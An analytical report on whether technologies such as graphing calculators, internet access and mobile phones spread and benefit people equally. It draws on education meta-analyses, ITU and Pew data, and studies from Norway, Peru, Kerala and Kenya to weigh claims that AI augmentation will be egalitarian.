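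Examination rules explain much of the difference. The College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement (AP) courses taken by American high-school pupils, has required a graphing calculator for AP Calculus since 1995, and about a third of the questions assume that the pupil has one. To prevent cheating, the rules banned phones and other devices that can communicate, so pupils still had to buy a calculator even if they owned a far more powerful phone. Teachers usually recommended the model but didn't pay for it, and they found a class easier to teach when everyone had the same buttons. Textbooks often printed the keystrokes for Texas Instruments machines. Cheaper rivals had little chance, and Texas Instruments came to dominate the American market.

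The graphing calculator worked well but stayed expensive for decades, a counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that only technologies that work badly are expensive. Falling production costs lower prices when buyers can switch to something cheaper, but exam rules and classroom conventions stopped them from switching.

The burden fell more heavily on poorer pupils. Families that could afford a calculator bought one, so their children could practise at home. Children who used the school's calculators only in lessons had less practice with the machine the exam depended on. A NAEP special study of advanced mathematics in the 1990s shows how hard it is to make such a test fair. Pupils could bring their own calculators, and the testers gave a scientific calculator to anyone who came without one. Every pupil then had a calculator, but some had better ones than others, so Ting's objection does apply here.

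Schools and libraries tried to narrow the gap by lending calculators. Many American high schools keep class sets or lend a calculator for the school year, though their budgets limit how many they can lend. In the 2010s Texas began requiring school districts to provide a graphing calculator for every pupil who took its eighth-grade mathematics test. This made access equal on test day, but taxpayers covered the calculators' high price.

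Free software eventually did more. Desmos, a graphing calculator that runs in a web browser or on a phone, appeared in 2011 and does most of what the dedicated machines do, but pupils couldn't use it in exams that banned phones and laptops. Some American states built it into their computer-based tests, and in 2024 the College Board moved the SAT in the United States onto computers with Desmos included. AP Calculus followed in 2025. Desmos had been free for thirteen years before American pupils could use it in the SAT. The missing complement was permission, which an exam board could grant in one decision. The software needs a computer, which costs more than a calculator, but schools often supply one and the College Board lends devices to pupils who have none.

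### What pupils learned

Researchers have run well over a hundred studies of whether calculators help or harm learning. The typical study compares pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who studied the same mathematics without them. A meta-analysis pools such studies and expresses each result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. With an effect size of 0.4, the average pupil in the calculator group scores higher than about two-thirds of the other group.

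The two main meta-analyses are by Hembree and Dessart (1986), who pooled 79 studies, and Ellington (2003), who pooled 54. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) compared the two sets of results in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for an English education charity. They gave more weight to Ellington, whose studies are more recent and whose methods they rated higher.

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
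|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving (1986 figure omits grades 4 and 7) | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The evidence here gives little support to the fear that calculators would destroy arithmetic. Pupils taught with calculators did about as well as other pupils when tested without them. Large gains appeared only when pupils could use calculators in the test, and these are hard to interpret because, as Loveless (2004) points out in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, part of such a gain may reflect practice with the machine. Most of Ellington's studies also tested pupils straight after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether any effects lasted.

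Calculator sellers have overstated this evidence. Texas Instruments' *Learning Gains from Teaching with Graphing Calculators* credits graphing calculators with the gains in Ellington's meta-analysis of 54 studies, but Hodgen and colleagues count only 22 that used them. Ellington did find larger effects for graphing calculators than for simpler models, although the results varied considerably. Drijvers, a researcher in mathematics education, describes the gains in the meta-analysis as small.

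### Whether weaker pupils gained more

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the 1986 article, compared the effects of calculators on pupils of different ability. When pupils could use calculators in the test, those of low and average ability improved in both calculation and problem solving, while the strongest improved only in problem solving, so the gap in calculation narrowed. When they could not use calculators in the test, average pupils still showed some gain, but the weakest and the strongest showed none. In these tests, the estimated effect on the weakest pupils' calculation was −0.11 across 13 studies, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

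Pupils' results with a calculator matter more when they will have one available later, as most adults now do. A shop worker who is bad at percentages is better off with a calculator, even if it never teaches them percentages. Results without a calculator matter for later learning, because a pupil who struggles with number facts may also struggle with algebra. In experiments on AI tutoring, researchers now also test pupils with and without the tool.

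Later evidence on weaker pupils is suggestive at best. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, reported gains for low-ability pupils that the 2003 article did not repeat. Blackwood (2025), in *Impact of Scientific Calculators on Mathematics Achievement in Low-Achieving Students*, summarises a study in which scientific calculators improved low achievers' problem solving, but this is only one study, and the meta-analyses found mixed results.

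The effect of calculators varies more clearly with age than with ability. Hembree and Dessart found that calculator use hurt fourth-graders' calculation on tests taken without calculators, with an effect of −0.15. The Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context* reports a similar pattern in NAEP's 2009 round, where fourth-graders who never used a calculator in tests averaged 242 points, those who sometimes did 237, and those who always did 208. This is only a correlation, and teachers may well give calculators to pupils who are already struggling.

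Comparisons between countries show a similar split by age. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of TIMSS 2007, an international test of mathematics and science. Among nine- and ten-year-olds, countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use scored lower than countries that restricted or banned calculators. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those with a ban. Countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove that the calculator rules caused the results, but the pattern fits the experiments.

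Gaps between groups of American pupils did not steadily close as calculators became common. Loveless tracked the share of NAEP arithmetic questions that pupils answered correctly without a calculator in 1982, 1990 and 1999. White pupils outscored Black pupils in every skill in 1982, by between 7 and 25 percentage points. Nearly all the gaps shrank in the 1980s and then widened again in the 1990s. The worst case was fractions at age 17, where white pupils' scores fell by nearly 18 points in the 1990s and Black pupils' by more than 33. Before the 1990s, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had called for less weight on pencil-and-paper calculation and for calculator use from the earliest grades. Calculators may have contributed to the widening, but their effect can't be separated from that of other changes in schools using these scores. The scores do show that gaps in a skill can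 widen even when nearly everyone has access to a cheap tool for it.

The best evidence that teaching made the difference comes from the Calculator-Aware Number project in England, which gave primary-school children free use of calculators and rebuilt the arithmetic curriculum around them. Teachers taught mental methods explicitly, such as breaking numbers into parts, and expected children to decide when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up by the mathematics educator Kenneth Ruthven compared these pupils with pupils at other schools, who did not have free use of calculators and practised quick-fire sums and standard written methods. The project's pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it and used calculators less often. The schools were not randomly assigned, however, so they may have differed in other ways.

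## Internet access

Internet access has spread less evenly than calculators, and it needs more complements. A calculator is a single purchase, while an internet connection costs money every month, depends on cables or masts that others must build, and is much less useful to people who cannot read.

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. About 93 percent of people are online in high-income countries, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The share is 82 percent in towns and cities and 63 percent in the countryside. The gap between town and countryside is wider in poor countries, where ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) put the share of rural people online at 14 percent, little more than a third of the urban share. Of the people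 offline in 2025, 96 percent lived in low- and middle-income countries, according to Giga, an ITU and UNICEF scheme to connect schools.

These figures understate the gap in internet use between rich and poor countries, because someone who goes online once in three months counts the same as someone who works online all day. In 2025 high-income countries had 39 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people and low-income countries had 0.6. An average subscription carried about 505 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and between 248 and 310 elsewhere. That is roughly 200 gigabytes per person per month in high-income countries and less than 2 in low-income countries, a hundredfold gap in traffic, compared with a fourfold gap in the share of people online. Much of that traffic is video, so the hundredfold figure surely overstates any difference in mental work. Price explains some of the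 gap, since a fixed connection in a low-income country, where one is available, costs more than a quarter of the average income.

Few poor countries run regular household surveys of internet use, so ITU estimates the missing figures with a statistical model. The model's inputs include mobile subscriptions, prices and national income per head, so some of the correlation between income and internet use comes from the model itself. ITU also revises old estimates when new data arrive. Its estimate of the share of people online in low-income countries rose from 23 percent in the 2025 edition to 32 percent in the 2026 edition. That is about three times the usual annual increase, so much of it is probably revision. The estimated share of urban residents online fell from 85 to 82 percent between the same editions, which is surely also a result of revision.

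### Do access gaps close by themselves?

The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, partly accepted the common argument that access gaps close by themselves over time. In a passage on race, its report *Falling Through the Net* (1999) said that falling prices might eventually let more people connect, but called waiting for them "a long-term solution".

The World Bank's *Internet users for Low Income Countries* and *Internet users for High Income Countries* give ITU's yearly estimates from 1990 to 2023. The lag in the table is how many years earlier high-income countries had the same share of people online as low-income countries, interpolated between annual figures.

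| Year | Low-income | High-income | Point gap | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.8% | 52.9% | 52 | 66 | 12 |
| 2010 | 3.7% | 69.0% | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| 2015 | 8.9% | 78.3% | 69 | 8.8 | 18 |
| 2020 | 18.8% | 90.0% | 71 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 2023 | 27.1% | 93.1% | 66 | 3.4 | 23 |

The ratio of the share of people online in rich countries to that in low-income countries has fallen throughout. The gap peaked at 72 percentage points in 2018 and has started to shrink, mostly because rich countries have almost nobody left to connect. Only the lag, in years, can distinguish a delay from something worse, and it has nearly doubled. Low-income countries were 14 years behind when 3 percent of their people were online. If they had stayed 14 years behind, 66 percent would have been online in 2023, but only 27 percent were.

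A ceiling of the kind described at the start of this report or slower growth could lengthen the lag, and internet use has clearly grown more slowly in low-income countries. They took 14 years to go from 3 to 27 percent online, while high-income countries took five. Slow growth can still end near 100 percent. At three percentage points a year, slightly faster than the pace between 2020 and 2023, low-income countries would reach 95 percent, ITU's threshold for universal use, in about 2047, up from 32 percent today. The last people to join usually take longest, so the real date would probably be later.

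Countries that grow richer leave the low-income group, so its average describes the places where growth failed. The countries that were poor in 1995 would show wider access as a group. ITU's revisions make little difference to the lag, which is about 25 years using either the 23 percent ITU first gave for 2025 or the 32 percent it gives for 2026.

The objection is right about the direction but overestimates the speed. Kurzweil forecast a lag of five years by 2015, but for the internet in the poorest countries it was 18 years and growing.

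### American households

The United States is an example of how the gap changes within one rich country. According to the World Bank's *Internet users for the United States*, the share of Americans online rose from 9 percent in 1995 to 95 percent in 2024. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, began tracking computers and modems by household income in 1994, and published four reports called *Falling Through the Net* between 1995 and 2000. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has run surveys since 2000. The table shows the NTIA and Pew figures side by side.

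| Year and source | What it measures | Lowest income band | Highest income band | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, NTIA | Internet at home | 7% | 60% | 53 | 8.5 |
| 2000, NTIA | Internet at home | 13% | 78% | 65 | 6.1 |
| 2000, Pew | Any internet use | 34% | 81% | 47 | 2.4 |
| 2021, Pew | Any internet use | 86% | 99% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 2025, Pew | Broadband at home | 54% | 94% | 40 | 1.7 |

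NTIA's income bands run from under $15,000 a year to $75,000 and over. Pew's lowest band is under $30,000. Because $30,000 buys about what $15,000 did in 1998, the poorest groups are roughly comparable. Pew's top band starts at $75,000 in the earlier rows and at $100,000 in 2025.

The 1990s reports caused alarm. NTIA found that the divide between the highest and lowest incomes had grown by 29 percent in a single year, and Larry Irving, who ran the agency, told the National Press Club that the digital divide was widening in many cases. The gap in percentage points was widening, as he said, but the ratio of the richest group's access rate to the poorest group's was falling. Between 1998 and 2000, home access grew by about 79 percent in the poorest group and 29 percent in the richest. Both trends are what we would expect early in the adoption curve if poorer households were adopting later.

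By 2021 the poor had nearly caught up in using the internet, but not in having a good connection at home. Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* reports Pew's 2025 figures for home connections, which are 54 percent for households with incomes under $30,000 and 94 percent for those with six-figure incomes. The lower figure has not risen in six years. Pew put it at 56 percent in 2019 and at 57 percent in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Some of these poorer households rely on a phone alone. The 40-point gap between rich and poor households is almost exactly the gap that remained in the two-group model at the start of this report when the follower group's adoption could not exceed 60 percent. About 60 percent of the richest group already had a home connection in December 1998, a level the poorest group has yet to reach.

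### The second-level digital divide

In *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), the sociologist Eszter Hargittai named the differences that remain among people who are already online. Hargittai watched a random sample of 54 internet users from a suburban New Jersey county try to find things on the web, such as tax forms or a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion. Some people found an item in seconds, while others needed many minutes for the same task or gave up. Younger people and those with more experience online did better, and men and women did about equally well. The sample was too small to pin down the effect of schooling or income, but Hargittai observed what people did, which most later surveys could not do.

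Two later surveys linked these differences to social class. Hargittai and Hinnant (2008) surveyed 270 Americans aged 18 to 26, a group that had grown up with computers. Those with more education and better-off backgrounds made more use of sites likely to improve their prospects, such as news, job listings and health or financial information. Hargittai (2010), in *Digital Na(t)ives?*, surveyed 1,060 first-year students at one public university in Chicago. Almost all had access, yet students with better-educated parents reported a better understanding of the web, as did men and white and Asian American students. Because the students rated themselves, confidence may explain part of the gap between men and women, especially as the New Jersey test had found no such gap.

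The Dutch sociologist Jan van Dijk built a general theory from findings like these. *The Deepening Divide* (van Dijk, 2005) describes four kinds of access that people need in turn: the motivation to go online, a device and a connection, the skills to use them, and the time and occasion to do so. On this view, as a society closes the gap in connections, inequality shifts to skills and use.

Van Dijk and Alexander van Deursen tested internet skills in the Netherlands, where nearly everyone was online. They gave nine internet assignments to 109 people, balanced by age, sex and education. People completed about 80 percent of the tasks that tested using a browser, 72 percent of those that tested navigating websites, and 62 percent of those that tested finding and judging information. They completed 22 percent of the tasks that required using what they found to reach a goal of their own. Age mattered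 mainly for the first two kinds of skill, whereas education mattered for all four. The generation gap should therefore fade as people who grew up with the web get older, but there is no similar reason to expect the education gap to fade.

A later survey of the Dutch population found that people with little education spent more of their free time online than highly educated people did. Better-educated people did more of the things that bring later benefits, such as looking up information and taking courses. Measuring intensity by hours of use would therefore rank the less educated as the heavier users, which is accurate for time spent but misses the difference in activities.

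Figures of this kind hardly exist for poorer countries. ITU counts people as having basic digital skills if, in the past three months, they have done at least one activity in each of five areas, such as sending a message with an attachment or changing a privacy setting. By 2025 only eight countries had supplied enough data to calculate the share of internet users who met this low standard, which ranged from 16 to 74 percent.

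### Who gained from a faster connection

None of this establishes whether the internet itself widens or narrows inequality, since educated people would do better than others with or without it. Norway's broadband rollout allows a cleaner test. Around 2000 the government set out to bring broadband to the whole country, but its budget was limited, so some municipalities got access points years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses official records linking workers to their employers to compare changes in wages and output between places that got broadband early and those that got it late.

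In Norway, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a municipality's households that could get broadband raised the hourly wages of workers with a college degree by about 0.2 percent and slightly lowered those of workers without one. If the effect scales, going from no coverage to full coverage would raise graduates' pay by about 2 percent. The productivity results followed the same pattern. Akerman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this happened because broadband helped graduates with abstract, non-routine work and replaced other workers in routine tasks. The effects are small, and Norway has good free schools and soon reached nearly equal access. It comes close to the outcome Loi described, in which people have equal access but gain unequally from it.

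Evidence from Africa was more hopeful, for a time. Around 2010, a series of submarine cables brought much faster internet to countries along the coast. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) compared people who lived within about 500 metres of a land cable with people who lived farther away, before and after the submarine cable landed. In three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, the chance of having a job rose by about 7 percent in one group of countries, 13 percent in another, and 3 percent in South Africa. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations. People with little schooling also gained work, though less of it was skilled. Where data on firms were available, there were also more new companies and more exports.

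The economist David Roodman later reanalysed the data and found that the results largely did not hold up. They changed when he used a different method to locate the surveyed villages on the map. The 500-metre cutoff also had no clear technical basis, and most of the location data was not precise enough to apply it. The African study is therefore weak evidence that the internet creates jobs for less educated people. The Norwegian result rests on firmer data, but a rich country where nearly everyone finishes school may be a poor guide to one with few formal jobs and scarce skills. There, a new company that hires a few graduates may also need a driver and a cleaner.

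### Laptops without lessons

Peru's government bought hundreds of thousands of laptops for schools but supplied little else. One Laptop per Child, the charity that designed the small, rugged machines, was founded by people who expected children to learn largely by exploring. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) studied about 320 poor rural primary schools, where a lottery had decided which ones got laptops first. The number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. Few of the schools had internet access, and teachers had little training in using the laptops in lessons.

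After 15 months, the children with laptops did no better in mathematics or Spanish than those without, but did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. A related trial gave about 1,000 laptops to children in Lima to use at home. They became much better at using the laptops, but their school results stayed the same and their teachers rated their effort lower.

*Laptops in the Long Run*, by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, is a ten-year follow-up of the rural programme that traced pupils from 531 schools through official records. The laptops had no significant effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, how well they did at secondary school, or whether they went to university. There were some signs that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The children did learn to use computers better, but the early gain in reasoning did not reappear.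 Their teachers rarely used the laptops in class, and the teachers' own digital skills had not improved. The study tested computers rather than internet access, but it suggests that giving poor children a cognitive technology was not enough to improve their educational outcomes over a decade.

### What public money changed

The largest American remedy, E-Rate, subsidised internet connections in schools and libraries. Congress created it in 1996 by extending universal service, the telephone-era principle that everyone should be able to get a basic line at a reasonable price wherever they live. From 1998 it cut schools' internet and phone bills by 20 to 90 percent, with the biggest discounts for the poorest schools. Phone customers pay for it through a charge on their bills, and the original budget was $2.25 billion a year.

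Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, estimated the effect of subsidies for school internet access, using data on every public school in California from 1996 to 2000. Because the size of the discount depended on the share of poor pupils, they could compare schools that faced different prices. By 2000, about 66 percent more classrooms were online than would have been without the subsidy. Urban schools and schools with many Black and Hispanic pupils responded most. Test scores did not change measurably, though two years is a short time to expect a change.

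According to NCES, 3 percent of rooms used for teaching in American public schools had an internet connection in 1994, 77 percent in 2000, and 94 percent in 2005. In 2000, roughly 60 percent of teaching rooms in the poorest schools were online, compared with 13 percent of households with incomes under $15,000. Prices were falling for both schools and households, but schools also had a subsidy that increased with need. Most poor countries have no comparable subsidy, and about half of the world's roughly six million schools are still offline.

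Subsidies for homes have done less. In 2021 Congress began paying part of poorer households' internet bills, and the Affordable Connectivity Program that followed took $30 a month off the bill. More than 23 million households had signed up when the money ran out in the spring of 2024, and Congress didn't renew it. Yet Pew's figure for home broadband among the poorest households was 57 percent both before the subsidy began and in 2024. Many recipients must have had some connection already, perhaps one they kept losing when money was short. In a government survey of recipients, about two-thirds said they had had patchy internet or none before they joined. A count of who is online doesn't capture the benefit of a steadier connection.

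The 2025 figure of 54 percent is the first since the scheme ended, but the evidence is too thin to attribute the drop to that. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,022 adults, with a margin of error of 1.9 points for the whole sample and a wider one for any single income group, so a three-point fall could be chance. Pew also changed how it reached people in 2023 and again in 2024, which makes the flat trend before 2025 less certain too.

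## Mobile phones and smartphones

The mobile phone is the best precedent for the claim that AI augmentation will be egalitarian. In the mid-1990s hardly anyone in a poor country had one. By 2025, 84 percent of women in low- and middle-income countries owned a mobile phone, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Women were 7 percent less likely than men to own one, which implies that about 90 percent of men did. Literacy took about two centuries to reach a similar share of the world's population.

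The poorest countries are well behind this average. Creamer Media's *Global number of internet users increases but the digital divide remains* (2026) reports, from ITU data, that 53 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone in low-income countries, compared with more than 95 percent in high-income ones. Rich countries had about 53 mobile subscriptions per 100 people around 2001, so low-income countries lag by very roughly 25 years. Their lag in internet use was already 23 years at 27 percent adoption, and it grows as adoption rises. Phones have therefore reached the poorest countries with less delay than the internet, but the difference is smaller than phones' reputation suggests.

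### Skipping the landline

Economists say a country leapfrogs when it skips a technology and goes straight to its successor. Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two landlines per 100 people, and most phone owners there have never had a landline at home.

A landline company has to run a wire to each house, and in a poor village few households will ever spend enough to repay the cost. A mobile mast serves everyone within several kilometres, so each new customer costs the company very little. Most landline companies were also slow state monopolies, while many governments licensed several competing mobile operators. The economist Robert Jensen, quoted in the World Bank's *Calling out poverty with mobile phones*, noted that phone companies in the Indian state of Kerala provided service because it was profitable, so the phones did not take money from other development projects.

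Prepayment opened phone service to people without a bank account or a regular wage. Landline companies billed customers at the end of the month, so they wanted a fixed address and some assurance that the customer would pay. A prepaid customer buys a small amount of airtime with cash and uses it up, and so can't run up a debt. In most of Africa receiving a call is free, so a phone with no credit is still useful. People with no money to spare learned to ring a friend and hang up before the friend answered, as a request to call back.

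Handsets became cheap too, and richer users sold or gave away their old ones. Nokia's 1100, a basic phone, went on sale in 2003 and sold more than 200 million units. People who could not afford a phone could share one. From 1997 Grameen, a Bangladeshi microlender, lent village women the money to buy a phone, and they sold calls on it by the minute. Sharing is still common. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* estimates that 710 million people, 9 percent of the world's population, went online in 2024 using a phone that was mainly someone else's.

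Computers had none of these advantages. Swaminomics' *Cellphones bridge the digital divide*, an Indian newspaper columnist's case for the phone, notes that a computer costs many times as much as a phone and needs continuous electricity, which is scarce in the countryside. A phone needs only an occasional charge, which a shop with a car battery can sell. Buchanan's point about networks also applies fully to phones, because each new owner is one more person for the others to call.

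### A signal and no phone to use it

Mobile internet use has spread less evenly than mobile calling. GSMA divides non-users into the coverage gap, people who live where there is no mobile internet signal, and the usage gap, people who have a signal but do not use it.

| Place and year | Online on their own device | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2015 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| World, 2024 | 58% | 38% | 4% |
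| Africa, 2015 | about 14% | about 45% | 41% |
| Africa, 2024 | 27% | 64% | 9% |

TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports GSMA data showing that the share of Africans with a signal rose by 32 points in nine years, while the share online rose by only about 13. Worldwide, the number of people without a signal fell from 1.38 billion to 0.3 billion, but the number who had a signal and did not use it fell only from 3.63 billion to 3.12 billion. Operators built the networks quickly, and lack of coverage now keeps relatively few people offline.

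The newest figures, for the end of 2025, show little change. GSMA (2026) counts 4.8 billion people online on their own device, about 59 percent of the world, and 3.4 billion who do not use mobile internet, 3.1 billion of whom live within reach of a signal. About 160 million people came online during 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) puts the African usage gap at 64 percent, the same as in 2024.

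The usage gap overstates how many people are missing out, because GSMA counts the whole population, including young children, whose lack of a smartphone is not evidence of a divide. About 93 percent of the people who do not use mobile internet live in low- and middle-income countries, which would be roughly 3.2 billion people. Yet GSMA's count of adults there who do not use it is only 1.4 billion. Most of the others must be under 18, although some are adults who borrow a phone. In sub-Saharan Africa, 25 percent of all people use mobile internet, compared with 42 percent of adults, so most adults there still do not use it.

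### The price of the cheapest handset

In GSMA's surveys, the cost of a handset is the main reason people who know about mobile internet do not use it, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of a month's income, and the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa 76 percent. For a person on an average income in low- and middle-income countries, it cost about 16 percent in 2024.

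These figures had been improving. A year earlier, the poorest fifth paid 48 percent, and Akwagyiram (2025), in *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa’s connectivity, report says*, gave 87 percent for sub-Saharan Africa. But the median price of an entry-level smartphone rose from $50 in 2023 to $54 in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. The falling prices Kurzweil describes have mostly produced better phones at the top of the market, while the cost of a screen, battery and memory sets a minimum price for the cheapest working phone.

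That floor is now rising because of AI. Data centres need so many memory chips that, according to GSMA, memory prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent in the spring, which makes at least a 3.6-fold increase in under a year. Sales of phones under $100 have collapsed. Smartphone makers shipped 20 percent fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Pham, 2026, *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% as memory costs push up prices*).

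GSMA estimates that 1.6 billion people in the usage gap could afford a $30 smartphone and 2.2 billion a $20 one, though it concedes that rising memory costs have made both prices unachievable. GSMA's members make money when more people go online, and it lobbies governments to cut taxes on handsets, so it has reasons to stress price. Its data also suggest other obstacles. Of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap, the 900 million not counted in the $20 estimate either could not afford even that phone or could already afford one and were offline for another reason, such as being too young or unable to read.

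### Women and men

GSMA defines the gender gap as the difference between men's and women's rates, as a percentage of the men's rate. In 2025 women in low- and middle-income countries were 12 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet and 13 percent less likely to own a smartphone. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that 810 million women and 595 million men do not use it. The table gives the share of adults using mobile internet, with the men's rates calculated from GSMA's ratios.

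| Region | Women, 2017 | Men, 2017 | Point gap | Women, 2025 | Men, 2025 | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 42% | 56% | 14 | 65% | 74% | 9 |
| South Asia | 17% | 50% | 33 | 51% | 68% | 17 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23% | 36% | 13 | 35% | 47% | 12 |

In both South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, women's mobile internet use in 2025 was almost exactly where men's had been in 2017, a lag of about eight years. By comparison, English women reached 50 percent literacy about a century or more after men. But the two regions are moving at very different speeds. South Asian women's use tripled in eight years, probably because a new Indian operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market in 2016 with months of free data and started a price war. In sub-Saharan Africa, the gap between women and men barely narrowed in percentage points, and because the population grew,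 the number of women not using mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million.

Women and men are almost equally likely to have heard of mobile internet, but women are less likely to use it. GSMA attributes this gap to social norms and to women's lower incomes and schooling, which make it harder for them to overcome handset costs and a lack of skills. The gap is two to three times as wide in rural areas as in towns.

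### Fish prices in Kerala

Owning a phone does not guarantee benefiting from it. The best-known evidence that phones benefit poor people comes from the sardine fishermen of northern Kerala. Sardines spoil within hours, and before phones a fisherman at sea could not know which beach had buyers. NextBillion's *Economics Focus*, a reprint of a 2007 magazine column, describes a January morning in 1997 when 11 fishermen at Badagara beach threw away their catch while 27 buyers waited at markets within 15 kilometres.

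Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied three neighbouring fishing regions that got mobile phone service in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. The signal reached far enough out to sea to cover most of the fishing grounds. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units (boats and their crews) and 15 beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001, and compared each region before and after it got service with regions that did not yet have it.

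Before phones, nearly every boat sold at its home beach. Afterwards, about a third sold elsewhere on a typical day. The spread of prices between markets, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average, fell from 60–70 percent to 15 percent or less. Waste, previously 5 to 8 percent of the daily catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less. Boats without phones gained less than those with them, but they still benefited because other boats no longer all landed their fish on the same beach.

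Phone service began on only three dates, one for each region, which is few for a statistical test. But the price spread fell sharply soon after service began in each region, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have matched the timing of the phone rollout in all three.

Later researchers mostly questioned how widely the result applies. Tenhunen, in *Digital ethnography of mobiles*, describes how Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell returned to the area and concluded that northern Kerala is a special case. Its coastline and credit arrangements let fishermen choose between markets, and conditions differ even on Kerala's southern coast. A fisherman doesn't benefit from knowing about a better price ten kilometres away if he owes money to a dealer who insists on buying his catch. The Oxford Internet Institute asked whether the findings apply to vegetable markets in Burkina Faso,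 and pointed out that the middlemen whom phones supposedly bypass are often essential to a market.

Tests with other goods gave mixed results. Jenny Aker's *Information from Markets Near and Far* (2010) found that mobile phones reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16 percent, a much smaller effect than in Kerala. Grain keeps for months, so a trader without a phone can wait for a better price. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten (2012) ran a randomised trial in 100 villages in Maharashtra, India, and found that farmers who received crop prices and weather forecasts by text message got no better prices, on average, than those who didn't. Phones seem to help most where goods spoil quickly and sellers can choose their buyer and reach another market.

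### M-Pesa and poverty in Kenya

M-Pesa shows that a phone can also stand in for a bank. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched it in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money by text message to anyone with a phone, and the recipient collects the cash from another agent. The service works on the cheapest handsets.

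Tavneet Suri and William Jack found in a 2014 study that a bad harvest, an illness or a lost job cut spending by about 7 percent in households without M-Pesa but hardly affected households with it, because relatives elsewhere could send money quickly. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, their 2016 article in *Science*, examined M-Pesa's effects over several years. By then nearly every Kenyan household had a user, so Suri and Jack could no longer compare users with non-users. They instead compared households by how many new agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010, and surveyed the same households again in 2014.

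Households that had gained more M-Pesa agents nearby were spending more per person in 2014. Suri and Jack estimated that, nationally, M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty. The effect was larger in households headed by women. About 185,000 women had moved from farming to running a business or selling goods as their main occupation.

In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that the study ignored how often tiny businesses fail and how often new ones merely take customers from existing ones. They said it also left out the rise in household debt and the profits that flow out of poor communities to Safaricom's shareholders. The objection about displaced businesses is weaker than the one about debt, because the study measured spending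 by households in the area, which should fall if one shopkeeper's gain is a neighbour's loss. Safaricom and a partner bank began lending through M-Pesa in 2012, so some of the extra spending in 2014 may have been borrowed. Agents may also have chosen to open in neighbourhoods that were about to do well anyway.

A randomised trial in Bangladesh avoids that last problem. In *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age*, Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues (2021) studied about 800 pairs of a poor rural family and a relative working in the city, and taught half of the pairs to use a mobile money service. The migrants sent home 26 percent more money, and the families' daily spending rose by 7.5 percent. However, the migrants also worked longer hours and reported worse health. The trial supports Suri and Jack's main claim that being able to send money by phone reduces poverty, though it is weak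 evidence for the exact size of the effect in Kenya.

### When the phone is the only connection

Fishermen checked prices by voice call, and M-Pesa runs on text messages. A $20 handset does both as well as the latest iPhone, so Ting's objection about better and worse phones hardly applies to the two studies that best support the egalitarian claim. The quality of the phone matters much more for using the internet. In 2024, 16 percent of the world's mobile internet subscribers, and 60 percent of those in sub-Saharan Africa, were using a 3G smartphone or a feature phone (a basic phone with a simple browser).

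Smartphones have narrowed the gap in internet access between richer and poorer Americans, but people who rely on a phone still have a worse version of the internet than their richer neighbours. Pew counts people as smartphone-dependent if they own a smartphone and have no broadband at home. In 2021, 27 percent of adults in households with incomes under $30,000 were smartphone-dependent, up from 12 percent in 2013, compared with only 6 percent of those in households with $100,000 or more. About 43 percent of the poorest group had no broadband at home that year, and nearly two-thirds of those people had a smartphone to get online.

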